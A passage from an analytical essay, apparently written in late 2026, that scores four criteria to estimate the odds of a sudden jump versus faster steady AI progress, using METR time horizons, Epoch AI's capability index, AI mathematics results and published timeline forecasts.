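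Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated the chances of very fast progress once AI can do all AI research. They gave a 60 percent chance of at least three years' progress in one year, a 20 percent chance of ten years' progress in one year, and a 10 percent chance of ten years' progress in four months. These figures come from a computer simulation whose inputs are partly guesses. One input, how much full automation would initially speed up research, ranged from twofold to 32-fold.

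### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he argues that this feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong as current data suggest just to sustain itself.

Naam's chart of the loop's strength links to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who ask when AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in staff or computing power. They start with two measurements. The first is that research effort and software efficiency have both been growing about threefold a year, so a given percentage increase in effort brings roughly the same increase in efficiency. The second is that making software 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score on Epoch AI's index by about 6.5 points. To keep the loop going, those 6.5 points would have to increase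 research effort by a factor of 2.7, or roughly 15 percent per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave researchers little measurable help. If the company's staff had since become four times as productive, as some of them reported, each point would have added 9 percent to their productivity. Even that is below the threshold, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. If the gain were 1.4-fold, the lowest figure in METR's survey of technical workers, each point would have added only about 2 percent. The loop would then need to be about seven times as strong to reach the threshold, which is within Naam's range.

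However, these are averages, and the effect of each point has probably been growing. If all the fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those points would have added about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. The average over 16 points therefore doesn't rule out that Anthropic has already crossed it.

Naam also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that steady progress has taken exponentially growing resources, and that companies may need better AI just to maintain their present pace. This last point fits Google DeepMind's steady trend. Naam's claim that there were no signs of acceleration looks weaker since METR's November assessment of Anthropic. But faster progress doesn't prove that the loop can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model with delays in which growth can be rapid without a self-sustaining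 loop, and such a loop can take a long time to show.

An acceleration could also sustain itself for a while and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, because AI will improve some parts of model training more than others. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed. After that, progress depends on parts of the work where AI helps less.

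### Patel's replies to the sceptics

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers the objection that AI is improving only at narrow tasks. Patel agrees that present models are worse than people at most jobs, including video editing. But AI research, like mathematics, has many results that a computer can check, so models can become very good at it before they are good at most other things. They could then build successors that are better at everything. Patel imagines one year bringing as much progress as the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

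Cindy Wu objects that most of the difficulty in building general AI is turning vague goals into measures a system can't cheat. Patel answers that good measures already exist. Developers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Methods developed for one task have also worked on others. Researchers designed the Transformer for translation, and it now also generates images.

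An AI system that was good at AI research could presumably improve training data, which had seemed to be another obstacle because data often depends on experts in other fields. Patel and a student, Jerry Han, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers do without knowing much about other fields.

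These replies are convincing for pre-training, where a single number measures most of what researchers want. They are less convincing for judgment and taste, since a research agent can improve a score without learning which projects are worth starting. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* adds that AI needs a source of problems to get good at solving them, and that the only source is slow, expensive work in the real world. If so, AI could advance rapidly in software and mathematics while its other abilities improved at a more ordinary pace.

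Even Patel's forecast of six years of progress in one year would be a sixfold speedup rather than a jump, and the progress would probably come as a series of models.

### Better tools or a new kind of inheritance

Chip design is the most obvious comparison for feedback in AI research, because computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades. Forethought estimates that r has been about 7 for computing hardware and about 5 for AI chips, well above most estimates for software. A high r alone did not cause runaway progress in hardware, because people still did most of the research and the number of engineers did not double every time chip performance did.

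AI software could avoid that limit, because a more efficient model can run as more copies on the same chips. If the copies can do the whole job, the research workforce grows automatically.

The other comparison is with human culture, which changed faster than genes did and also sped itself up. Ord describes work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the human population grew faster as it got larger, because more people produced more ideas and better technology supported more people. This continued until the twentieth century, when richer families started having fewer children.

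Feedback alone does not guarantee runaway acceleration. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points out that mutation rates and mate choice also evolve, so evolution improves some of its own mechanisms, yet it has never accelerated out of control.

AI research in 2026 is closer to chip design than to culture. People choose the direction and use AI for parts of the work, and a new generation of models still takes months. It would look more like culture if AI agents ran whole projects and passed what they learned to their successors within days. The rapid increase in AI-led work at Anthropic makes that change more plausible than it was a year ago, but Claude still did none of the work entirely alone.

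### What feedback adds to the odds

Feedback scores 1.2, slightly in favour of jumps. As a rough guess, AI would already be contributing noticeably to research in 60 percent of the futures that contain a ten-year jump and in 50 percent of those that don't. If AI were not contributing noticeably, the score would have been 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. The score is not higher because a jump would require progress to run about 40 times as fast as before while each new model still took three months.

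A score of 1.5 would be reasonable if the gains between successive models kept growing, for example if a new model arrived within a few months of the last one and improved on it as much as earlier models had improved in two years. If progress speeds up only because developers produce small improvements more often, the score should go back to 1.

The score for pace is 2, which moderately favours faster progress. Clear signs of AI speeding up research seem about twice as likely in futures where AI progress becomes much faster as in futures where it doesn't, perhaps 80 percent against 40. On the same guesses, finding no such signs would have scored 20 ÷ 60, or about 0.33. The evidence doesn't justify a 3, because the clearest signs come from one company and the feedback loop may still be too weak to sustain itself.

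The pace score should rise to 3 if trials show that each extra point on the index adds at least 15 percent to research effort, or if acceleration continues for a year at several companies without faster growth in their staff or computing power. It should fall to 1.2 if AI comes to lead more than half of the research at Anthropic and the company's models still improve no faster than they do now.

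## Checking the scores against measured progress

If any of the four criteria made jumps much more likely, there might already have been one in AI progress since 2024. There could also have been a change of pace, or neither.

### Telling a jump from a change of slope

Quantities that grow by doubling are easiest to compare on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling has the same height and steady growth is a straight line. If a time horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

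H = H₀ × 2^(t ÷ d)

A jump lifts the line but leaves it as steep as before, so later models stay a fixed distance ahead of the old trend. A faster pace makes the line steeper, and the lead over the old trend grows every month. If the doubling time falls from d to d′, the lead after t months is

t × (d ÷ d′ − 1)

| Months since the change | Lead after a six-month jump | Lead if doubling time falls from 7 months to 3.6 |
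|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 0 months |
| 4 | 6 months | 3.8 months |
| 8 | 6 months | 7.6 months |
| 20 | 6 months | 18.9 months |

Between four and eight months after the change, the two cases are almost impossible to tell apart. One model above the line is therefore weak evidence, and the next few models matter more.

### METR's time horizons

METR gives skilled people and AI agents the same self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50 percent chance of success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can keep running.

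From 2019 to early 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with more long tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. Growth sped up around 2024 but has not clearly sped up again, since 3.6 months is longer than 89 days (2.9 months).

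Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a horizon of one hour. Going from one hour to 27 takes about 4.75 doublings, for which the old trend would have needed 33 months. It took about 20 months from March 2025, so models finished 13 months ahead. An earlier starting point gives a longer lead:

| Starting point | Horizon then | Doublings to 27 hours | Months needed at the old rate | Months taken | Months ahead |
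|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 8.9 | 62 | 44 | 18 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 3.6 minutes | 8.8 | 62 | 36 | 26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, March 2025 | 1 hour | 4.75 | 33 | 20 | 13 |

All of these leads are far shorter than the ten years AI Impacts required for a substantial jump. They also built up over many releases, so even the 26-month lead was not a single jump.

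METR could hardly have measured a jump equal to ten years of progress if one had happened. At seven months per doubling, ten years is about 17 doublings, which would turn a one-hour horizon into 145,000 hours, or 72 years of full-time work. METR has no tasks remotely that long. The model would have solved every task, and METR could have reported only that its horizon was too long to measure.

The 27-hour figure also comes from a newer and harder set of tasks than the one-hour figure. Changing the tasks can by itself change the trend. METR's January revision cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. People had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, so METR estimated how long the others would take.

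METR's analysis treats the human times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in them and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, since a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If such an error affected only the new tasks, the lead since March 2025 could be from 5 to 22 months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which might also distort the doubling time.

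Past forecasts are a useful check because a large jump should make extrapolations fail badly. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60 percent chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast was much too low. The horizon reported in November was 27 hours, close to Cotra's original forecast.

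Forecasts of a sharper break did worse. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen fairly good arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, because developers were scaling up reinforcement learning and doing much larger training runs. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and Greenblatt saw no very large jumps. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, by contrast predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up more of developers' computing budgets. METR's November figures show no return to seven-month doublings.

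### Epoch AI's capability index

Epoch AI's index covers more subjects than METR's tasks and shows a similar speedup. Epoch AI first reported that the best score had grown about 90 percent faster since April 2024 than in the two years before, and that the growth of METR's horizons had sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. In September 2026, it described the change as two separate lines. Models without long reasoning had improved by 6 points a year, while the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024.

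To see whether this was a jump or a change of slope, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and compared how well they predicted the following six months. It used four measures: its own index, METR's horizons, a mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, a pair of lines predicted best. Reasoning models brought a one-off rise, the step of 5 to 16 months at o1, and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

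A single straight line predicted WeirdML scores best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained them for such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change in slope.

The biggest step on the index came before 2024. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, about 13 points more than the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous model. That is roughly two years of progress at 6 points a year, but it came a year after OpenAI released the first GPT-3.5 model, so GPT-4 was perhaps a year ahead of trend. It then led the index for about a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 points in February 2024.

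Epoch AI's line of 6 points a year begins with GPT-4, so it includes the flat year that followed but leaves out the rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. This makes the later acceleration look sharper than it was. If the original GPT-3.5 was about as good as the June 2023 version, a line starting with GPT-3.5 would rise by about 8 points a year, and the pace would then have increased by a factor of about 1.7 instead of 2.3.

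The index shows no second bend. Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a page listing that researcher's findings, gives GPT-6 Astra the top score of 166 in September 2026. One of the first reasoning models, o1-mini, scored 136.6 two years earlier, and a gain of 14 points a year from there would give about 165. GPT-6 Astra was thus only about five weeks ahead of a line that began before AI was much help with research.

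This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved almost twice as fast after October 2025. Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic was catching up. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150 in November 2025, just after Gemini 3 Pro scored 153. Anthropic's public models gained about 13.5 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Opus 4.5, and about 17 a year between Opus 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 164 in September 2026. The rate rose by a factor of about 1.3, close to the 1.4 that METR found when it included other developers' models.

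### Whether Claude Mythos Preview was above trend

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public, is the best candidate for a jump by a single model. In March 2026, METR estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a wide interval, but considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had. The 16-hour figure looks on trend, since at 3.6 months per doubling, Opus 4.6's 12 hours in early February would have grown to about 16 by late March. This comparison is uncertain because the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

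Two forecasts based on capability scores show how much uncertainty that leaves. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted about 16 hours in April, before METR published its result. Todd estimated around 40 hours from Anthropic's version of the capability index. If Todd was right, the model was nearly five months ahead of trend, but METR's tasks could not have distinguished 40 hours from 16.

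Mythos Preview was also about five months ahead of the trend on Anthropic's index, but that trend is based only on Anthropic's models. When outsiders converted the score to Epoch AI's scale and added OpenAI's and Google's models, Mythos Preview was close to the industry's trend. Much of the apparent jump may therefore have been Anthropic catching up with the rest of the industry.

Todd's other leading explanation is an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. A developer that spends this much more on one model gets some of its future progress early. Later models should fall back towards the earlier trend unless spending keeps growing as quickly. Anthropic credited human research for the gains it could identify.

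Anthropic's estimates of the change in slope depend heavily on where the bend is placed. Progress became 1.86 times as fast if the bend is at Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it is at Opus 4.6. The second estimate is so high because almost all of the new line then depends on a single model, and a step can't be told apart from a steep slope on such a short line. Stronger unreleased models followed, so Mythos Preview probably combined a modest step, worth five months at most, with the start of a faster trend at Anthropic.

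### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the strongest candidate for a jump in a single field. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, under which good approximate answers to many optimisation problems are as hard to find as exact ones (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). On 20 November, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Four days later, OpenAI settled how quickly computers can multiply very large matrices. AI had solved no problem of comparable fame at the start of the year.

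The matrix result is the easiest to test for a jump because mathematicians have tracked one number, ω, for decades. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω operations, and the best known value of ω fell from 2.807 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990 and 2.3713 in 2024. The new value is exactly 2.25, and no method can do better, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. At the average rate since 1990, the fall from 2.3713 to 2.25 would have taken about 1,000 years. At the average rate since 1969, it would have taken 15 years, or 13 after subtracting the two years since 2024. By the AI Impacts method, this is a jump of more than ten years at either rate.

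But it is a jump in mathematical knowledge, while AI's mathematical ability had grown much more steadily. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold. By January 2026, AI had solved a few of the lesser-known problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. By April, Epoch AI had also found a faster trend on the mathematics index, which is further evidence that an advance was coming.

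GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index in September. If that index is anchored to the same models as the general one, with GPT-5 at 150, scores rose 20 points in 13 months, compared with 16 on the general index. AI was therefore improving somewhat faster in mathematics than in other subjects, but its mathematics was nowhere near ten years ahead.

A steady rise in ability can still produce several proofs in quick succession, because a famous problem is either solved or not. Suppose 10,000 agents each attempt a problem once, each with a one in a million chance of solving it, and this chance grows tenfold every four months. The probability that at least one agent succeeds is 1 percent at first, about 10 percent after four months, 63 percent after eight and almost 100 percent after a year. Real agents share methods and mistakes, so their attempts are not independent,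 but the pattern would be similar. If several famous problems are about equally hard, agents will solve them within months of one another.

People could therefore tell from earlier successes that AI was getting better at mathematics, but not when it would be good enough to solve the most famous problems, because nobody knew how hard those problems were on the same scale as competition questions.

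Both sides of the takeoff debate can claim some support from this. AI's ability rose smoothly while its visible results came abruptly, much as Christiano would expect. But a model that could win an Olympiad medal had very little effect on research mathematics, which fits Yudkowsky's view that precursors matter little. If AI research has a similar threshold, AI's effect on it could be just as abrupt without any jump in the underlying ability.

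### How measurements create and hide jumps

Benchmarks usually become too easy to distinguish the best models within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Its index gets round this by linking easier and harder tests through models that have taken both. The method resembles the one behind its mathematics index, which gives a model of ability θ the following chance of answering a question of difficulty b:

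1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The parameter a sets how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. When a is 0.2, a model 10 points above a question's difficulty answers correctly 88 percent of the time, a model 30 points above does so 99.75 percent of the time, and a model 40 points above 99.97 percent. The last two models are more than eight months of progress apart, yet their results are almost identical, so a jump could go unnoticed until somebody wrote harder questions.

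Scores for finished models also change as new results come in. GPT-5.5 Pro's score was 159.4 in late May 2026 and 161.7 in September. That revision equals two months of progress, although the model was the same.

A choice of success rate can matter just as much. In a simplified version of METR's curve, a model with horizon H completes a task of length T with probability

1 ÷ (1 + (T ÷ H)^b)

If b is 1, the task length that the model completes 80 percent of the time is a quarter of its 50 percent horizon. By Todd's figures, Opus 4.6 could do 14-hour tasks half the time but only one-hour tasks 80 percent of the time, so b is about 0.5. With a curve this flat, a task's length predicts only weakly whether the model can do it. Some readers of *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80 percent trend had returned to its earlier slope after o3, while the 50 percent trend stayed steep. METR regards the two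 trends as very similar, and some of its staff suspect that noise has raised the recent 50 percent figures.

Tasks that need judgment show how a pass mark can hide gradual progress. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. METR still rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A count of useful evaluations would miss that improvement. If the next generation produces several useful evaluations, the count will jump from zero even though the ratings show only another step.

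AI may be improving more slowly at ordinary work than on any of these tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's 80 percent trend, which gives 26.7 hours for September, with OpenAI's and Google's disclosures about tasks their own staff give to AI. OpenAI's figure works out at about 12 minutes and Google's at about nine. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied.

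The gap in level isn't direct evidence for or against jumps, since two lines far apart can be equally steep. The difference in growth matters more, but it comes from four months of data at one company, where staff may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve. Some of those tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. METR's own tests support part of the criticism, because agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

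Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*. Nobody has shown that an extra point on an AI test always means the same increase in ability, the way an extra degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature. Tests can rank models, but the size of the gaps between them depends on the test.

Measuring jumps in years only partly solves this problem, because the size of a jump still depends on which curve an analyst uses to extend the old trend. METR found that an exponential curve fit the data for models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which is some reason to extend the trend exponentially.

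An average score could hide a jump in one ability, but the available scores differ only modestly. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, a gap equal to about five months of progress. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering.

### Effects on the scores

Between 2024 and 2026, AI's measured ability began to rise faster, with a small jump at o1 and perhaps another at Mythos Preview, but no jump was close to ten years' worth of progress. This best supports the jump score of 0.8 for reinforcement learning, the period's most important new method, which brought a gain worth months of progress and then a steeper trend. The score of 1 for concentration also holds up, because since GPT-4 lost the lead, no model has stayed ahead for longer than the three and a half months between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

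Measured progress is a weaker test of the jump scores of 1.2 for secrecy and for feedback. The one withheld model that stood out was at most about five months ahead, which gives no reason to raise the secrecy score. But people who expect a jump only once AI can do most AI research would also have predicted three years without one, so its absence is weak evidence against their view.

The record supports keeping reinforcement learning's pace score at 1.2. Measured progress sped up when the method arrived and has not slowed to its earlier rate, despite good arguments that it would.

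The pace score of 2 for feedback looks too high. It relied mainly on evidence from Anthropic, and the industry's best scores were still on the 2024 line in September 2026. Faster research this year may not show up in public models until next year, so a straight line is only mild evidence against faster progress. As a rough guess, a straight line had a 60 percent chance of appearing by now if AI is about to improve much faster and 70 percent if it isn't, which lowers the score to about 1.7. The line reaches 175 points in June 2027, and a best public score above 180 by then would justify going back to 2.

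## Combining the scores

The table below collects the scores for all four criteria, with feedback's score for pace at the revised figure of 1.7.

| Criterion | Jumps | Main reason | Pace | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 1 | A few close rivals are common in industries that never jump | 1.2 | The leading developers' computing power is growing faster than the world's |
| Secrecy | 1.2 | A hidden lead could grow until the leader has no close rivals | 0.9 | Developers repeat some of one another's work |
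| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 0.8 | Developers train directly for many useful abilities, which improve smoothly | 1.2 | Developers have a second way to turn computing power into ability |
| Feedback | 1.2 | Research could speed up enormously between one model and the next | 1.7 | AI already speeds up research, most clearly at Anthropic |
| All four multiplied | 1.15 | | 2.2 | |

### The chance of a jump

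The AI Impacts survey suggested starting odds of about 1 to 9, or 10 percent. Multiplying these odds by 1.15 gives 1.15 to 9, or about 11 percent. Together, the four criteria hardly change the starting figure, because secrecy and feedback raise it slightly and reinforcement learning lowers it again.

Someone more worried about jumps could choose quite different numbers. As an illustration, suppose this person starts at 1 to 4, or 20 percent, and scores concentration 1.5, secrecy 1.3, reinforcement learning 0.6 and feedback 1.5. The new odds are

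¼ × 1.5 × 1.3 × 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.44

or about 30 percent. This person sees more danger in a few companies placing very large bets, but also finds it more reassuring that developers train directly for the abilities they want.

### Linked criteria

The 30 percent is too high even on those assumptions, because concentration and secrecy often go together. A company with few rivals has less reason to publish, and methods are easier to keep secret when few people know them. A forecaster who already knows that an industry is concentrated therefore learns little from finding out that it is also secretive.

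Suppose that 45 percent of technologies that jumped came from concentrated industries, compared with 30 percent of those that didn't. Concentration then scores 45 ÷ 30, or 1.5. Suppose also that, among technologies from concentrated industries, 64 percent of those that jumped came from industries that were also secretive, compared with 60 percent of those that didn't. Secrecy then multiplies the score by only 64 ÷ 60, or 1.07, so the two features together score 1.5 × 1.07 = 1.6, instead of the 1.95 from multiplying their separate scores. With the joint score, the odds fall to 0.36 and the chance of a jump to about 26 percent.

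The scores in the table have less of this problem, since concentration scores 1 for jumps. The link between secrecy and feedback matters more, because both scores account for the possibility that a leader uses a private model to pull away from its rivals. If their joint score should be 1.3 instead of 1.44, the final figure falls from 11 to 10 percent. But the link could also justify a higher joint score, because a secret model may be a serious advantage only if it greatly speeds up research. A joint score of 1.8 would give 14 percent.

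Future evidence for different scores could be linked too. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dylan Patel* (2026), the analyst Dylan Patel says he expects Anthropic and OpenAI to have most of the world's usable computing power by 2028, because they can earn more from each chip and so outbid everyone else. That would make the industry more concentrated and give the same two companies more chips for automated research. A forecaster who raised both scores in response would need to check that they hadn't counted the same evidence twice.

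### Which judgement matters most

The jump score for feedback is the most disputed of the four. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research, and *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research institute GovAI, says that automating it could add the equivalent of millions more. GovAI thinks the resulting loop could radically speed up progress despite diminishing returns, while Naam thinks the loop is several times too weak to sustain itself. Both arguments are mainly about pace, though.

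In both the table and the illustration with the joint score, the other three criteria multiply to 0.96. The whole difference between 11 and 26 percent therefore comes from the starting odds and the score for feedback:

| Feedback's score for jumps | Starting from 10 percent | Starting from 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 percent | 16 percent |
| 1.2 | 11 percent | 22 percent |
| 1.5 | 14 percent | 26 percent |
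| 2 | 18 percent | 32 percent |
| 3 | 24 percent | 42 percent |

The starting odds matter more. Raising them from 10 to 20 percent has the same effect as raising feedback's score from 1.2 to 2.7, which would require evidence nobody has yet. Someone who starts at 10 percent would have to score feedback above 9, on a scale that stops at 3, to conclude that a jump is more likely than not.

The argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano matters again here, because the estimate depends on how likely the hominid line is to be the right comparison. A person could reach 20 percent by giving it a one in nine chance, assuming that a jump would then be certain, and using the survey's 10 percent otherwise. Reaching 50 percent would take a four in nine chance. Developments in the AI industry since 2024 do little to settle which of these weights is right.

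### The combined score for pace

The evidence on pace is clearer. Three of the criteria favour faster progress, and only secrecy counts weakly against it. A forecaster who started with even odds between a large speed-up and progress at the earlier rate should now think the speed-up about twice as likely.

These criteria overlap more than they do for jumps. Reinforcement learning is one way developers make models good at research, and a large fleet of chips is more useful to a company whose AI can run experiments on it. If the feedback score already accounts for everything in the concentration and reinforcement learning scores, the combined score falls from 2.2 to about 1.5, and someone who began at even odds ends at 60 percent instead of 69.

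A person who agreed with Naam and scored feedback 1 would still get a combined score of 1.3, which is modest evidence for faster progress. That evidence would disappear if the leading developers reached the limit of the world's chip supply before AI could do much more of the research.

### Forecasts made in 2026

Forecasts of powerful AI made in 2026 range from the following year to the 2050s, partly because people mean different things by the term. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) separates several milestones, including AI that takes over AI research, AI that can do nearly everything better than people, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

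The forecasts below come from Christiano, Patel, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, a group called the AI Futures Project, to which Kokotajlo belongs, and a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Main kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence, if nobody slows down | One in three by November 2027 | Feedback |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 | Measured trends, then a model of feedback |
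| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Direct training on checkable tasks, then feedback |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Over 50 percent before 2029 | Feedback |
| Erdil | The same | About 20 percent before 2029 | Feedback |
| The panel's median expert | AI better than most professionals at all mainly non-physical work | 2050, if it happens this century | Mixed |

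None of these forecasts depends on a jump. The first five are about how much AI research will speed up, and the panel's forecast is only about when AI will reach a certain level.

In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview published on 16 November, Christiano gives a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. He gave the same odds for a fast takeoff in 2018, but that forecast was about how quickly world output would grow and had no date. He bases the new forecast on the increasing automation of AI development, which he says is rapidly increasing the amount and quality of labour that goes into it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026).

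Christiano also sees very little chance that the transition will look smooth. This can be consistent with his old position, because progress could be continuous and still too fast for anyone to adjust to. Suppose superintelligence is six years away at the old rate, but developers get there in one year by releasing a better model every month. Each model would bring six months of progress in one month, five months more than at the old rate. Claude Mythos Preview was about that far ahead of the old trend on Anthropic's index. A year of such monthly releases would transform AI without a single ten-year jump.

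The AI Futures Project changed its forecast several times in 2026, mostly in response to measured trends. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's middle estimate for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because METR's time horizons were doubling faster than the group had thought. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, but the dates hardly changed.

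METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed them a great deal. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from it that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Their methods give different dates:

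| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI-led work at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only simulations that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so the forecast of 2027 does not depend on runaway progress. The simulations include that speed-up, and most of them also start from a higher estimate of AI's current research ability.

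The simulations are the weakest of the four. In August, even the group's most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. METR's estimate is also uncertain. If METR was ten times as likely to report such a figure when the true speed-up was that large as when it was smaller, a 4 percent chance should rise to only about 29 percent. Someone who trusted the August model should still doubt the 1.7. If the model is unreliable, there is little reason to rely on the few simulations that happened to match that figure. Lifland and colleagues are still trying to work out why the model was wrong.

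Other measurements from the same group looked slower. *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in 2025, described a takeoff during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to about 75 percent, and by November they thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings can be right, because the earlier one averages many measures and the later one is about research at a single company.

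Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also thinks METR mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying about their internal progress. Anyone who believed them had therefore counted much of this evidence before METR published it.

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel cites METR's findings and the rise in AI-led work at Anthropic, but the most distinctive part of the argument is its comparison with mathematics.

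AI has become extremely good at well-defined mathematical problems, but Ord has pointed out that there is little sign it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel thinks this limitation matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, which takes more than solving problems, while AI companies mostly want to find methods that make better models, even if no one can explain why they work. The researcher Sholto Douglas told Patel that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier. An AI system that persistently combined known ideas might find many improvements that people had missed.

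This argument relies on direct optimisation, because developers can train AI on research tasks with measurable results. It also suggests that progress could jump if AI tried an overlooked idea, since Ngo argued from the example of neural networks that such an idea can bring a large gain. But agents searching through thousands of these ideas would probably find the useful ones one after another, so progress would be fast but not very uneven.

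The comparison with mathematics is weaker in one respect, because checking a formal proof usually takes little computing power, whereas testing a training method on large models takes a lot, and computing power is scarce. Patel also still believes that present models lack basic learning abilities, and said so to a reader whose experience of using AI at work didn't match this picture.

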